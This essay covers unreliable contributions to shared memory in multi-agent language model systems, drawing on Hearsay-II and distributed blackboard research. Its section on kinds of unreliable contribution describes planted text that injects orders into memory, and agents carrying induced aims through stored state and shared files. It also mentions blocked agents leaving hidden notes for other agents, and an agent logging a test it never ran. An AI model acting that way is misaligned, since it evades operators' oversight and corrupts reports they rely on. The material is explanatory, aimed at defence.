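# Containing unreliable contributions in language model systems whose agents share a memory

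## What do the agents share, and how can a contribution be unreliable?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and generates a continuation. A language model agent is software built around such a model that can also take actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or editing a file. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task, and designers often give them a shared memory, a store that all of them read from and write to as they work. This lets one agent build on what another has found, but it also means that one agent's mistake or an outsider's lie can mislead every agent that reads the store.

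Programmers faced a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built blackboard systems. In these systems, independent modules cooperated through a common database, and the system had to reach right answers even though the modules were often mistaken.

### Agents, windows and orchestrators

*Beyond Self-Talk*, a survey of multi-agent systems (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), divides an agent into a model with short-term and long-term memory, an interface that turns inputs into prompts, and a set of actions. The model itself keeps no record between calls, so the surrounding program assembles a prompt each time from the developer's instructions, the user's request and a history of the work so far. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once. The model may reply with an answer or a tool call, a short structured request such as "run this query on the orders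 database". The program carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again.

An agent can use only what its model learned in training and the text in its window. The window can fill up, and the model's performance declines before it is full. In a guide for developers, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this as "context rot": the more text the window holds, the less accurately the model recalls that text.

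One way around the limit is to split a task among several agents, each with its own context window. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or itself a language model, then decides which agent acts next and what it sees. In the design that Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends to beginners, a lead agent starts specialised subagents and manages them. Findings pass from one subagent to another through the lead agent, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that critical details often go missing after several such handoffs. A shared memory avoids these handoffs by letting each agent read the others' findings directly, but it also removes any checking that the lead agent did when passing them on.

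The store may be a log of messages, a state object (a set of named fields that each agent updates), a database of notes that outlasts the task, or a tree of files. In Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 16 agents used a shared codebase as their memory and produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) traces the move from private memories to central stores and notes the problems that came with it: clutter, agents competing to write at once, and no control over which agent may see what. Each item in a store is an entry, and the agent, tool, user or outside document it came from is its contributor.

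### The blackboard comparison

*Blackboard Systems* (Corkill, 1991) explains the older design by describing a group of specialists seated in front of a large blackboard with a problem written on it. Each specialist watches until the board has enough information for them to contribute, then adds a contribution to the board, which may allow another specialist to contribute.

A blackboard system has three parts. The blackboard is a global database of input data, partial solutions and competing alternatives. The knowledge sources are independent modules that each specialize in one aspect of the problem and need no information about the others. The control component is separate from the modules and decides what runs next. When a change on the blackboard triggers several modules, each sends the control component a quick estimate of what it would contribute and how much computation that would take,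 and the control component picks one. The first blackboard system was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program of the 1970s.

In a language model system, the shared memory corresponds to the blackboard, the agents to the knowledge sources, and the orchestrator to the control component. The NASA report *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems* quotes H. Penny Nii of Stanford describing a blackboard system as "a collection of intelligent agents" around a board.

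The match is loose, though. Corkill insists that a common database does not by itself make a blackboard system, and gives the extreme example of a set of FORTRAN routines that share a block of memory. Corkill also requires the modules to interact closely under a separate control mechanism. The design that Anthropic calls shared state has "no central coordinator". Its agents read the store, act on what they find and write back. By Corkill's test, such a system has the shared store of a blackboard system but lacks the separate control mechanism.

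Knowledge sources also differed from one another, like specialists with different training, whereas agents are often copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a trial in which 30 agents started work on the same game project at the same moment, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Copies that make the same choices also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four of them may be little better evidence than one copy's answer.

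### A running example: the checkout outage

Suppose an online shop's checkout begins to fail at 14:00. Four agents investigate, and each appends its findings to a shared log. The database agent examines the database, the release agent examines recent code changes, and the network agent examines connections to outside services. The repair agent carries out the fix.

The true cause is an expired security certificate. Without a valid one, the shop cannot connect to its payment provider, so every payment fails. The checkout program retries each payment several times and holds a database connection open while retrying. By 14:05 the database has no connections left.

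The database agent writes entry 1, "Root cause: the 13:50 release exhausts the database connections." The shortage of connections is real, but the release did not cause it. The release agent reads entry 1, searches the 13:50 release for anything that touches the database, finds a changed query and writes entry 2 in support. The network agent has meanwhile found the rejected certificate, but with two entries already pointing to the database, it writes entry 3, describing the payment errors as a side effect. The repair agent undoes the release, but checkout keeps failing. Entry 2 looks like independent confirmation of entry 1, but the release agent wrote it only because it had read entry 1.

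A developer's blog post, *using claude code agent teams for incident investigation*, describes a real incident in which a team of Claude agents divided up the search for the root cause and found it in minutes. Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that once one theory has been explored, later investigation leans towards it, as in the example. The manual suggests having five agents try to disprove each other's theories, but gives no measurements of how well this works.

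Anthropic's researchers measured something close to the network agent's lapse. They split facts among groups of four agents so that the agents' shared evidence favoured the wrong option, while facts that only single agents held pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option in about 85% of episodes. Groups running the other models did so in between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. For most of the models, then, the difficulty was getting a lone, decisive fact past an apparent consensus.

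### The life of an entry

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) expresses the traffic between an agent and its memory in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent's decision rule π produces an action a from the current input x, the goals g and whatever the reading function R fetches from the memory M. The updating function U then produces the next state of the memory from the old state, the input, the action, the feedback o from the environment and any reward signal r. At the next step, R reads from this updated memory. When agents share a memory, other agents' actions also update M. One bad write can therefore affect many later steps, and entry 1 can be traced through them.

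*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) defines a write to memory as five things: the writing agent, the content, the scope (who may see it), the place in time, and the provenance (where the content came from). A bare log may hold little beyond the content. An agent can also express a claim with more certainty when it writes it down. The database agent knew that the database was full and only guessed that this was the cause, but it recorded a "root cause" in the log. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a user made a claim in one session and the agent's stored notes sometimes expressed it more confidently than the user had. When the testers edited those notes, the agents relied on the claim less.

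**Storage.** Many systems compress new material and merge it with old, which can lose detail. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for memory systems, gives the example of "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" being shortened to "allergic to peanuts". A system may also keep an outdated fact after its replacement arrives, or discard a valid fact that wrongly appears to contradict an older one. When agents write in parallel, their updates can overwrite each other or vanish, according to developers' reports collected in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

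A shared memory can also fail to store a correction. Margalit and colleagues found that their own memory service could reject a contradicting entry as a near-duplicate before its contradiction detector had examined it. In the outage, for example, "the 13:50 release does not exhaust the database connections" might be rejected this way because it shares nearly all its words with entry 1.

**Retrieval.** When a store is too large for the context window, software must select the entries each agent sees, usually those closest in meaning to the current request. The software can miss the entry that matters or return a similar one from another situation. It can also return an outdated entry. For example, one agent updates a customer's address, but another keeps retrieving the old one. Sometimes an agent receives nothing. One developer complained that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on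 to subsequent agent".

**Reading and acting.** The retrieved entry is now in the agent's context window and influences what the agent does. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a sufficiently prominent memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent used, in what order and with what inputs. In the outage, the agent's action is the rollback, which stays in force even if somebody later corrects the log.

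**Summarising.** Afterwards an agent condenses the log into a note for future incidents: "Checkout failure after a release: undo the release." The note omits the certificate, the author of entry 1 and any sign that entry 1 was a guess. It is also more general than the log, and the next team to face a checkout failure will start from it. Lin and colleagues warn that distilling a bad entry into a lesson can make it rank higher in retrieval and seem more authoritative.

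### Why a stored claim can act as an instruction

In the general scheme that Garg and colleagues set out, retrieval inserts memory entries into the agent's prompt alongside the current request. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's words, tool results and other agents' entries as one sequence of text, mostly in ordinary language. Markers can show where each part begins and who supplied it, and training can teach a model to give the parts different weight, but this learned tendency can fail. The model has no built-in mechanism to ensure that it treats an entry only as data, whereas a well-written database program prevents a customer's name from running as a command.

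A classical knowledge source was typically a program with a fixed procedure, so a false item on the blackboard could give it bad input but not new orders. An entry in a memory shared by language model agents can do both. An agent may act on a claim, such as "The 13:50 release caused the outage", or on an order, such as "undo the 13:50 release and skip the remaining checks". Even logs written in good faith contain many sentences that fall somewhere between the two. In prompt injection, an attacker deliberately exploits this weakness by placing text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction.

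Agents also have trouble judging whether a claim is true. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still got about 85% of its route choices right, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

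### Kinds of unreliable contribution

Contributions go wrong in different ways, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. The outage log could contain any of these:

| Kind | What is wrong | Example from the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The contributor had no evidence for it | "The connection limit fell at 13:50", when no agent looked up the limit |
| Reasoning error | The evidence is real but does not support the conclusion | Entry 1 |
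| Stale fact | It was true at the time of writing and no longer is | "The database has no free connections", read after a restart |
| Lossy summary | A qualification that mattered has gone | "Payment errors are a side effect", from a note that added "certificate not yet checked" |
| Wrong author | The entry credits a claim or decision to someone who did not make it | "The engineer on duty chose the rollback", when an agent chose it |
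| Planted text | An outsider composed it to mislead agents | A customer's error report with a hidden order to switch off fraud checks |
| Entry by a compromised or misaligned agent | The writer has legitimate access and pursues some other aim | The repair agent logs a test that it never ran |

An invented fact is exposed as soon as somebody looks for the evidence. A reasoning error is harder to detect because the evidence exists, and anyone who checks entry 1 will find a database with no free connections. A stale fact was true when it was written, so no check made at that time can catch it.

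An entry attributed to the wrong author does a different kind of damage. In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Ward (2026) describes noticing that an agent was following a decision Ward had never made. An earlier agent had recorded it in a document under Ward's name. The decision was the opposite of what Ward wanted, and Ward caught it only by happening to read the later agent's reasoning. This is one practitioner's account, though Ward reports several such cases and gives a plausible reason for them: training teaches agents to defer to human decisions, so a human's name on an entry stops them from doubting it, when doubt might have exposed the error.

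An attacker can plant text in the shared memory without access to it. Lin and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker only alters a web page. An agent reads the page during its normal work and records the content itself, so the entry carries an honest agent's name.

An entry from a compromised or misaligned agent names its writer correctly, but the writer itself is unreliable. An outsider may have taken control of the agent, or the agent may follow aims that its operators did not intend. Lin and colleagues report a study in which researchers induced such aims through the agents' standing instructions. The agents could write the aims into stored state for a later agent to pursue, even if that agent ran on a different model. When the researchers disabled the memory tool, some agents passed the aims on through shared files.

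Something similar has happened without anyone setting it up. Ward recounts an OpenAI incident report from August 2026, in which agents that had been blocked from some action left notes for other agents in a shared file store, and the notes reappeared in directory names after the files were cleaned up.

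## How did the first blackboard system reach right answers from error-prone modules?

In the checkout outage, a single wrong entry misled three agents. The speech program Hearsay-II typically had dozens of wrong words on its blackboard soon after it started on a sentence, yet its final version interpreted about 90% of its test sentences correctly. A group at Carnegie-Mellon University developed it as part of a speech-understanding project that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 1971 to 1976.

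Hearsay-II answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts, such as "What has McCarthy written since nineteen seventy-four?" Its vocabulary had 1,011 words, and a grammar defined which sentences were legal. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980), Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues trace its errors to two sources. Speakers vary and hesitate, and background noise interferes, so the sound departs from the intended message. The modules then apply incomplete theories of speech to that sound and make mistakes of their own.

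Since nobody could remove these errors at the source, the designers treated understanding as a search among many candidate interpretations for the one that best fits the sound. They set three requirements. Some sequence of module actions must lead to the correct interpretation, the system must rate that interpretation above every other complete one it generates, and the work must stay within a limit on time or memory. Much of the design deals with the conflict between the first requirement, which favours keeping many alternatives, and the third, which favours discarding them early.

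### Levels, links and competing hypotheses

The blackboard had a separate level for each way of describing the utterance: sound measurements, short segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases. A hypothesis was a tentative claim about one stretch of the recording at one level, for example that the word BY runs from 0.52 to 0.72 seconds. Each hypothesis had a label, a start and end time, and a credibility rating from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to be correct.

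Links connected each hypothesis to the lower-level hypotheses that supported it and to the higher-level ones built from it. A module could follow these links from a phrase down to its words, then to their syllables, and then to the segments of sound.

Two hypotheses competed if they gave incompatible readings of the same stretch of sound, and Hearsay-II kept both. A module that proposed a word for an interval did not overwrite another module's proposal, and no module had to choose between them immediately. One word could also belong to several competing phrases, so the system did not have to recognise it again for each phrase.

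These were the main modules in the version of September 1976:

| Module | Task |
|---|---|
| SEG | Cut the sound into segments and estimate how well each matches 98 speech-sound labels |
| POM and MOW | Propose syllables from segments, then words from syllables |
| WORD-SEQ | Join words into short sequences, using a rough version of the grammar |
| PARSE | Check each sequence against the full grammar |
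| PREDICT | List every word that the grammar allows just before or after a phrase |
| VERIFY | Test each listed word against the sound |
| CONCAT | Attach the words that pass to the phrase |
| RPOL | Calculate credibility ratings |
| STOP | Discard hopeless rivals and end the search |

The designers deliberately made several of these modules less reliable to save processing time, where a later module could correct the mistakes in less time than was saved. WORD-SEQ, for instance, checked only whether each pair of neighbouring words could occur together. It needed less than 1% of the processing time of the full grammar, but it let through some sequences that were ungrammatical as a whole. PARSE then caught these errors, and it had to examine only the few sequences that WORD-SEQ had selected.

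Erman and Lesser (1978) explain in *Hearsay-II* that keeping the modules anonymous to one another let programmers add or replace one without rewriting the rest. The modules still had to correct one another's guesses, and Erman and Lesser wanted errors corrected as soon as possible, to limit their consequences.

### Rating, rejection and stopping

The RPOL module ran at high priority immediately after any action that created or changed a hypothesis. It combined the ratings other modules had given the hypothesis with the ratings of linked hypotheses. A new hypothesis therefore had an overall rating before the system chose its next step. The rules for combining ratings were ad hoc, whereas a rival system, HWIM, calibrated each module's ratings on test data.

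The ratings assumed that a hypothesis is more credible when it fits with others that also agree with the sound. Entry 2 in the outage was different because it came from a search that entry 1 had prompted. In Hearsay-II, PREDICT also looked for words because of a phrase already on the board, but being predicted did not make a word more credible. VERIFY had to match each predicted word against its own stretch of the recording, and most of the words failed.

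Modules could also reject a hypothesis outright. PARSE rejected word sequences that broke the grammar, and VERIFY rejected words that did not match the sound. The system also rejected a phrase if every word that could precede it failed, or if every word that could follow it failed. Once all the phrases built on a word sequence had failed, the system rejected the sequence, which prompted WORD-SEQ to produce new ones by shortening existing sequences or bringing back candidates it had passed over because of their low ratings.

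Rejected hypotheses stayed on the board, marked as rejected. Erman and Lesser note that the final version never deleted a hypothesis and never explicitly revised a rating when the supporting evidence changed. Instead, it created new hypotheses with their own ratings. An earlier version had updated ratings automatically through the links, so the framework supported automatic updates even though the final version didn't use them.

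STOP acted when a phrase covered the whole utterance and so became a candidate answer. The search continued, since the first candidate was not necessarily the best. For each partial phrase, STOP used the words already on the blackboard for the rest of the utterance to estimate the best rating that any full extension could reach, and it deactivated the phrase if that estimate fell below the candidate's rating. RPOL applied the same test to hypotheses that arrived later.

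The search ended when no promising extension remained or when the system ran out of its allotted time or memory. If it ran out before finding a complete sentence, it returned a few highly rated fragments, preferring long ones that overlapped little.

### Choosing the next action

The system often had more than 200 actions waiting to run, so it needed a way to decide which action, prompted by which hypothesis, to run next. This decision is called the focus of control. *Focus of Attention in the Hearsay-II Speech Understanding System* (Hayes-Roth and Lesser, 1977) described the scheduler that made this decision.

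Each module consisted of a condition program and an action program. The condition program declared in advance which kinds of change on the blackboard should trigger it, such as the arrival of a new syllable. When a monitor detected such a change, it queued the condition program. When the condition program ran, it looked for hypotheses that its module could work on. If it found some, it queued an action with a stimulus frame, which listed those hypotheses, and a response frame, which described the changes the action would probably make, such as "new words between these two times".

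The scheduler used these descriptions and the state of the board to calculate a priority for every waiting action, then ran the action with the highest. Actions gained priority if they started from credible hypotheses and were expected to improve greatly on the best existing work in the same part of the utterance. Length counted as well as credibility. Because the condition program supplied the descriptions in a standard form, the scheduler needed no built-in knowledge of any module.

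When one contributor's wrong result gets a high rating, it can draw others away from better work, a problem called distraction. The scheduler limited this by tracking how much processing had occurred since the best hypotheses appeared. If no module soon built them into something larger, the system lowered its confidence in them. It also tended to schedule work on similarly rated rivals together, so the search covered more alternatives where the evidence was ambiguous and fewer where one reading stood out.

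When the whole search stalled, two further modules raised the number of words or sequences that the proposing modules should put forward, and MOW then released candidates it had held back. Later blackboard systems put such control decisions on a separate blackboard.

### Eighty-six wrong words out of ninety

Erman and colleagues trace a 2.25-second recording of the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" through 39 steps. The first modules worked upwards from the sound and put 90 words on the blackboard, of which 86 were wrong. The four correct words were ARE, BY, AND and FELDMAN, so ANY and FEIGENBAUM were still missing.

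WORD-SEQ built four starting points, or islands, from these words: ARE at the beginning of the sentence (rated 97), AND FELDMAN at the end (90), EIGHT (85), and SHAW AND MARVIN (75). The last two were wrong, but the grammar allowed them as fragments, so PARSE accepted all four.

The system first tried to extend ARE. The grammar allowed 292 words after it, and VERIFY rejected 277 of them because they did not match the sound. Of the 15 left, the wrong word REDDY was rated 85 and the right word ANY only 65. The phrase ARE REDDY was then rated 91, ahead of ARE ANY at 86.

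Neither new word was rated highly enough to justify continuing straight from ARE REDDY, so the scheduler turned to the other islands. A program that always followed the highest-rated phrase would have continued from ARE REDDY. NINE matched the sound after EIGHT, but SEVEN, the only word predicted before EIGHT, did not match, so the system soon rejected the phrase.

AND FELDMAN did better. Of 100 words that could precede it, 24 passed the sound test, and FEIGENBAUM scored highest, at 80. REDDY had scored 85, but it covered only 0.26 seconds of sound, while FEIGENBAUM covered 0.78. The scheduler therefore gave priority to building on FEIGENBAUM and postponed work on ARE REDDY.

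Several words could come before FEIGENBAUM, and their ratings were too close to settle the matter. The resulting phrases differed much more in what could stand next to them:

| Phrase | Correct? | Rating | Best available neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BY FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | Yes | 84 | ANY, 65 |
| ABOUT FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | No | 83 | WHAT, 10 |
| CITE FEIGENBAUM AND FELDMAN | No | 83 | THESE, 25 |
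| ARE REDDY CITED BY | No | 80 | ANY, 30 |

ANY still had the rating of 65 with which it had lost to REDDY, but REDDY was not among the ten words the grammar allowed in front of BY. Five of those ten failed the sound test, and the next best word after ANY had a rating of only 25.

CONCAT attached ANY to the front of the phrase. Because ANY was also the last word of an existing phrase, ARE ANY, CONCAT joined the two phrases into the complete sentence, with a rating of 85. STOP then deactivated several dozen competing hypotheses.

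The system had kept ARE REDDY because its rating of 91 meant that it might still lead to a better sentence, and now returned to it. CITED could follow, with a rating of 60, and then BY, but the grammar then allowed only ANY, which matched the sound at that point poorly. The last row of the table shows this attempt. ARE HUGH and ARE YOU failed in the same way. With no promising action left, STOP accepted the correct sentence.

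No module corrected the rating of REDDY. The word sounded more like that quarter of a second than ANY did, so a check confined to the quarter-second would have favoured it. The system rejected REDDY because no good sentence could contain it, and could do so because ARE ANY was still on the board when the rest of the sentence had been built from the other end.

Having two correct islands also gave the system two routes to the answer. In other sentences, module errors blocked the route from one correct island, but the system succeeded from another. The system joined phrases from different islands in about half of the runs with this grammar, and about 80% of the joined phrases were correct. With more complex grammars, only about 35% were correct. Agreement between neighbouring words is strong evidence only if the grammar forbids most combinations, and the simpler grammar permitted just 1.7%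 of possible word pairs.

### What the experiments measured

Opportunistic scheduling means choosing each action according to the current state of the board. In one experiment, Hayes-Roth and Lesser compared it with an unordered version, which repeatedly ran every applicable condition program and then every action those programs had prompted. Opportunistic scheduling had a word-for-word error rate of 29%, compared with 48% for the unordered version, and took less than half the processing time.

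A second experiment compared an island-driven version, which could begin anywhere in the utterance, as in the example, with one that began with single words at the start and worked from left to right. The island-driven version had an error rate of 33%, and the left-to-right version 53%. On utterances that both recognised correctly, the island-driven version took 70% as much processing time as the other.

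The differences within each experiment are large, but the rates cannot be compared between experiments because, as Erman and colleagues warn, the vocabularies, grammars, test data, stopping rules and state of the modules all differed. The finished system misrecognised at least one word in 19% of its test sentences and misunderstood 9%, so neither 29% nor 33% is its error rate. The second comparison also changed two things at once, because the islands could contain several words while the left-to-right search began with one.

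That second change matters because another group got the opposite result. *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control* (Paxton, 1976), from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), compared island-driven with left-to-right processing, among other choices, on 60 simulated utterances. According to Erman and colleagues, the SRI experiments favoured some forms of left-to-right search, as did tests with HWIM. They attribute the conflict to the other groups' use of single words as starting islands, because single-word ratings were unreliable, and note that such islands had also done worse in Hearsay-II. If they are right, starting from the best available evidence helps only when that evidence is fairly good.

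When modules run at the same time, one may read a hypothesis and act on it after another module has changed it, much as agents writing in parallel can overwrite each other's updates. The usual remedy is to lock the relevant part of the store. Erman and Lesser describe a simulation of Hearsay-II on several processors in which locking limited effective parallelism to between four and six. Without locks, it rose to 14, and the results were just as accurate.

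They attribute this to the way changes triggered modules. If a module acted on an outdated value, the change to that value would probably trigger the same module again, and it would redo its work. If that didn't happen, another module with different knowledge might correct the result. The simulation used an early version that only worked upwards from the sound, so it does not show that the complete system could have worked without locks.

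### Where opportunism did harm

The designers originally scheduled everything opportunistically, so modules at higher and lower levels could act on an interesting segment or syllable as soon as it appeared. Erman and colleagues found this "ineffective and harmful" at the lower levels, because the ratings there were too inaccurate to guide the search.

The words proposed from sound alone were unreliable. They included only about 75% of the words spoken, and correct words ranked about 4.5 on average among some 20 wrong competitors for the same stretch of sound. Pursuing only the top-rated word would usually have meant pursuing a wrong one. Single segments and syllables gave the scheduler even less information.

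The final version therefore completed each lower level before starting the next. It labelled all the segments, then proposed all the syllables, and then proposed a selection of words. Opportunistic scheduling began only with word sequences, whose ratings combined evidence from several words and from the grammar.

Erman and Lesser add that opportunism made the low-level modules more complicated. A module had to check whether new information allowed a decision it could not make before or contradicted one it had already made. If it contradicted an earlier decision, the module might also have to change other decisions that depended on it. In the early version, one module needed between ten and a hundred runs to verify a single word. Its replacement needed one run and kept the intermediate results off the blackboard.

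The first complete version, finished in January 1976, got more than 90% of its sentences wrong with a vocabulary of 250 words. The version of September 1976 used the same blackboard framework and interpreted about 90% correctly with four times the vocabulary. The designers had replaced most of the modules in between, so we cannot credit the improvement to the change in scheduling alone. But the two versions show that a shared board, ratings and a scheduler were not enough to produce right answers. The modules also had to supply meaningful ratings by the time the scheduler relied on them.

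Performance still depended on how tightly the language constrained the search. In one test with 34 utterances, the rate of misunderstood sentences ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% as the designers varied the vocabulary and grammar. The hardest settings took up to 3.4 times as long as the easiest.

### HARPY, the rival without a blackboard

HARPY, also from Carnegie-Mellon, was the most accurate system in the DARPA project, and it had no cooperating modules at this stage. It used the same program as Hearsay-II to cut the sound into segments. Its builders combined the grammar, the pronunciation of every word and the rules for how adjoining words run together into a single network. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile. Every path from start to end was a sentence the grammar allowed, spelled out as a series of speech sounds.

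HARPY compared the network with the recording one segment at a time. The score of a path that reaches node n at segment i is

Sᵢ(n) = m(n, i) + the best Sᵢ₋₁(p) among all nodes p that lead to n

where m(n, i) measures how well the node matches the segment. After each segment, HARPY dropped every path whose score was more than a fixed amount worse than the best. If many paths had similar scores, it kept them all and slowed down. If one was clearly ahead, it kept few. Typically it had to match only about 3% of the nodes.

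In September 1976, HARPY misinterpreted 5% of its test sentences and Hearsay-II misinterpreted 9%. HARPY also needed about a third of the computation, 28 million instructions per second of speech compared with 85 million for Hearsay-II. Erman and colleagues call the results directly comparable because the systems had the same task and test data, but the comparison they reprint lists 184 sentences for HARPY and only 22, from a single speaker, for Hearsay-II. With 22 sentences, 9% is two errors, so the true difference in accuracy could be larger or smaller than it looks.

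Erman and colleagues suggest three reasons for HARPY's lead. Its search took little enough computation that it could keep pursuing paths through several badly matched segments. Hearsay-II had to discard alternatives earlier, so it was more likely to lose the right one. HARPY also had better rules for the sounds at the boundary between words. Finally, its builders had spent more time on testing and tuning, while the Hearsay-II team replaced most of its modules late in the project. Only the first reason concerns the architecture. Erman and colleagues point out that Hearsay-II could have adopted the same boundary rules.

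HARPY's builders must express all relevant knowledge in one uniform form before the work begins, and the resulting network grows very large as the language becomes more complex. Erman and colleagues recommend HARPY's method for tightly constrained tasks and reserve the blackboard for tasks where no adequate procedure is known. If a problem suits HARPY's method, using separate contributors that must correct one another adds an unnecessary source of error.

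### Conditions the design depended on

Hearsay-II had to handle mistakes but not deceit. DARPA's goals specified "cooperative speakers", and the project's own members wrote the modules. RPOL relied on the ratings those modules supplied, and the design included no test for a module that overstated its evidence. Because modules were anonymous to one another, they would have worked on a hypothesis falsely rated 100 regardless of which module had posted it.

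The modules also stayed the same from one sentence to the next. The designers set the scheduling parameters by watching the system during training runs and did not change them during tests. WORD-SEQ used statistics on its past behaviour to determine when more candidates were not worth seeking. Such settings remain useful only while a module keeps making the same kinds of error at about the same rate.

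The set of possible answers was also closed, because the grammar and vocabulary determined every legal sentence. The system could therefore list everything that might stand next to a phrase and, if nothing on the list fit, conclude that the phrase was wrong. It eliminated EIGHT this way. In the checkout outage, nobody has a complete list of possible causes, so ruling out the known ones would not prove anything about entry 1.

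Finally, the recording remained available and did not change, so VERIFY could test any proposed word against the same segments, regardless of which phrase had suggested it or how highly that phrase was rated. All the modules shared this recording and one board. A later version gave up that arrangement and was spread over several processors with partial views. Even the shared recording did not protect against misplaced segment boundaries. Only SEG wrote to the segment level, and although it kept 98 possible labels for each segment, it produced just one set of boundaries. If it put a boundary in the wrong place, the board held no alternative, and every later test used the faulty one.

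## What happened when blackboard systems passed each other wrong results?

Every module in Hearsay-II could test a word against the same complete recording. Victor Lesser, one of its designers, and Daniel Corkill later studied networks in which no node had all the evidence. Each node was a whole blackboard system with its own board and sensors, and it received information about the rest of the problem only through messages from other nodes. In this respect, a language model agent is more like a node than like a Hearsay-II module, because it has its own context window and reads what other agents report.

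### Sharing results before they are certain

Around 1980, designers of distributed programs usually divided a task so that each processor had enough data to solve its part completely and correctly with little help. Lesser (1991), in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, calls this arrangement "completely-accurate/nearly-autonomous". It works only if the evidence divides the same way as the task, which is often not the case. For example, several listening posts might track vehicles by sound. Each microphone has a short range and is error-prone, vehicles pass from one post's area into the next, and sending all the raw sound to every post would take too much communication.

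In 1981 Lesser and Corkill proposed an alternative, the functionally accurate, cooperative approach. Nodes send one another tentative conclusions, some of them incomplete, wrong or inconsistent, and revise their own as others arrive. Only the final answer has to be accurate enough to use. No node stops to wait for a message or to confirm that all the nodes have consistent, current information.

A node that uses other nodes' results has to do more than one that works alone. It has to do its best with the data it has and reconsider its decisions when better information arrives. It has to use another node's partial result as a constraint on its own work, even if some of that result conflicts with its own data. Like Hearsay-II, it also has to keep competing interpretations and a record of what each is based on.

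Errors are supposed to die out because wrong results don't combine with others into larger ones. If a vehicle track runs up to the edge of one node's area, the next node should soon detect the sound of a similar vehicle moving at a similar speed. If it does, the two fragments are joined and both become more credible. Otherwise, the track remains a fragment while competing tracks grow longer.

Lesser works through a case with two nodes, A and B, that detect aircraft by sound in overlapping areas. A's microphone picks up an aircraft at times 1 to 3 but misses it at times 4 and 5. It also picks up echoes of the same aircraft at times 4 to 7. Using only its own data, A joins the real signals to the echoes and rejects the whole track as an echo. B detects the aircraft at times 5 to 10 but has too few points to confirm it.

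B then sends A its part of the track. A can now connect times 1 to 3 with B's track by assuming that its own microphone missed the aircraft in between. A still has to explain its signals from times 4 to 7. B's data helps confirm that most of them are echoes, and the aircraft the nodes have just found explains where the echoes came from. Neither node could have reached this answer by adopting the other's, because A had to split its own track and reinterpret both halves.

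It can be hard to tell when a result can't be extended. Lesser points out that the information needed to extend it may not exist yet, may be waiting for a node to process it, or may never come. The result's rating should fall only in the last case. Lesser and Corkill later built a simulated network, but their team never wrote the code to lower the rating of a hypothesis that nothing could extend.

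### Three copies of Hearsay-II

The first test of the approach used three complete copies of Hearsay-II, each of which received one part of the recorded sentence. Each copy selected its own tasks and messages, and the copies exchanged only hypotheses about phrases. According to Lesser, they reached the same result as the single system, slightly faster, while transmitting a limited amount of information.

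No node had the whole sentence, but the three stretches overlapped so that at least one node had all the sound of each word. The designers arranged this because VERIFY, the module that tested words against the sound, could not distinguish a poor match from missing data. The agents in the checkout outage had no such overlap. One had evidence that the database was full and another had the rejected certificate, but neither piece alone showed how the failure had happened.

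The experimenters also made communication unreliable. Lesser and Corkill report in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* that performance declined gradually with up to half the messages lost, and that nodes could often make up for a missing message by doing more computation themselves.

This figure concerns lost messages, not false ones. A node that misses a message still has its own data and work, but a false message gives it a reason to abandon them. In the later simulation, too, the network could lose messages at random but delivered the rest unaltered. We therefore can't infer from a tolerance for 50% loss how many false entries a shared memory can hold before the agents reading it make errors.

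### Distraction

The nodes in the speech experiment unintentionally sent each other false results. A node with noisy data could not find the right interpretation without help, but it often produced a wrong one quickly and sent it out. Nodes with better data then tried to extend the wrong result instead of their own correct ones. The resulting delay, which Lesser and Corkill call significant, affected the nodes with good data as well as the one with bad data.

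The worst-informed node could also be among the first to report. Lesser describes it as having weak constraints, which presumably means that its data did little to rule out wrong interpretations. Similarly, the database agent in the outage saw a full database and a recent release, and it saw no evidence against a connection between them.

*Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) describes another waste of effort in the same experiment. A node that had already found a good solution for its own part had no way to switch to a new problem, so it kept producing worse alternatives.

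Lesser attributes distraction partly to nodes treating another node's hypothesis exactly like one of their own. This made the network robust, since no node depended on receiving anything in particular from the others. But each node then used a single rating to judge both whether a hypothesis was likely to be true and whether to drop its current work to build on it.

The order in which agents did their tasks also contributed. In one of Lesser's examples, two agents search parts of the same problem, and each always takes its highest-rated task. Agent 1 has tasks rated 95 and 90. Agent 2 has finished its best task and has two left, rated 50 and 40. It takes the one rated 50, which produces nothing useful. If agent 1 had done its 90-rated task first and sent the result, agent 2 would have lowered the 50 to 40, raised the 40 to 60, and chosen the right task. Lesser therefore recommends that an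 agent with plenty of promising work start with whatever would most help an uncertain neighbour.

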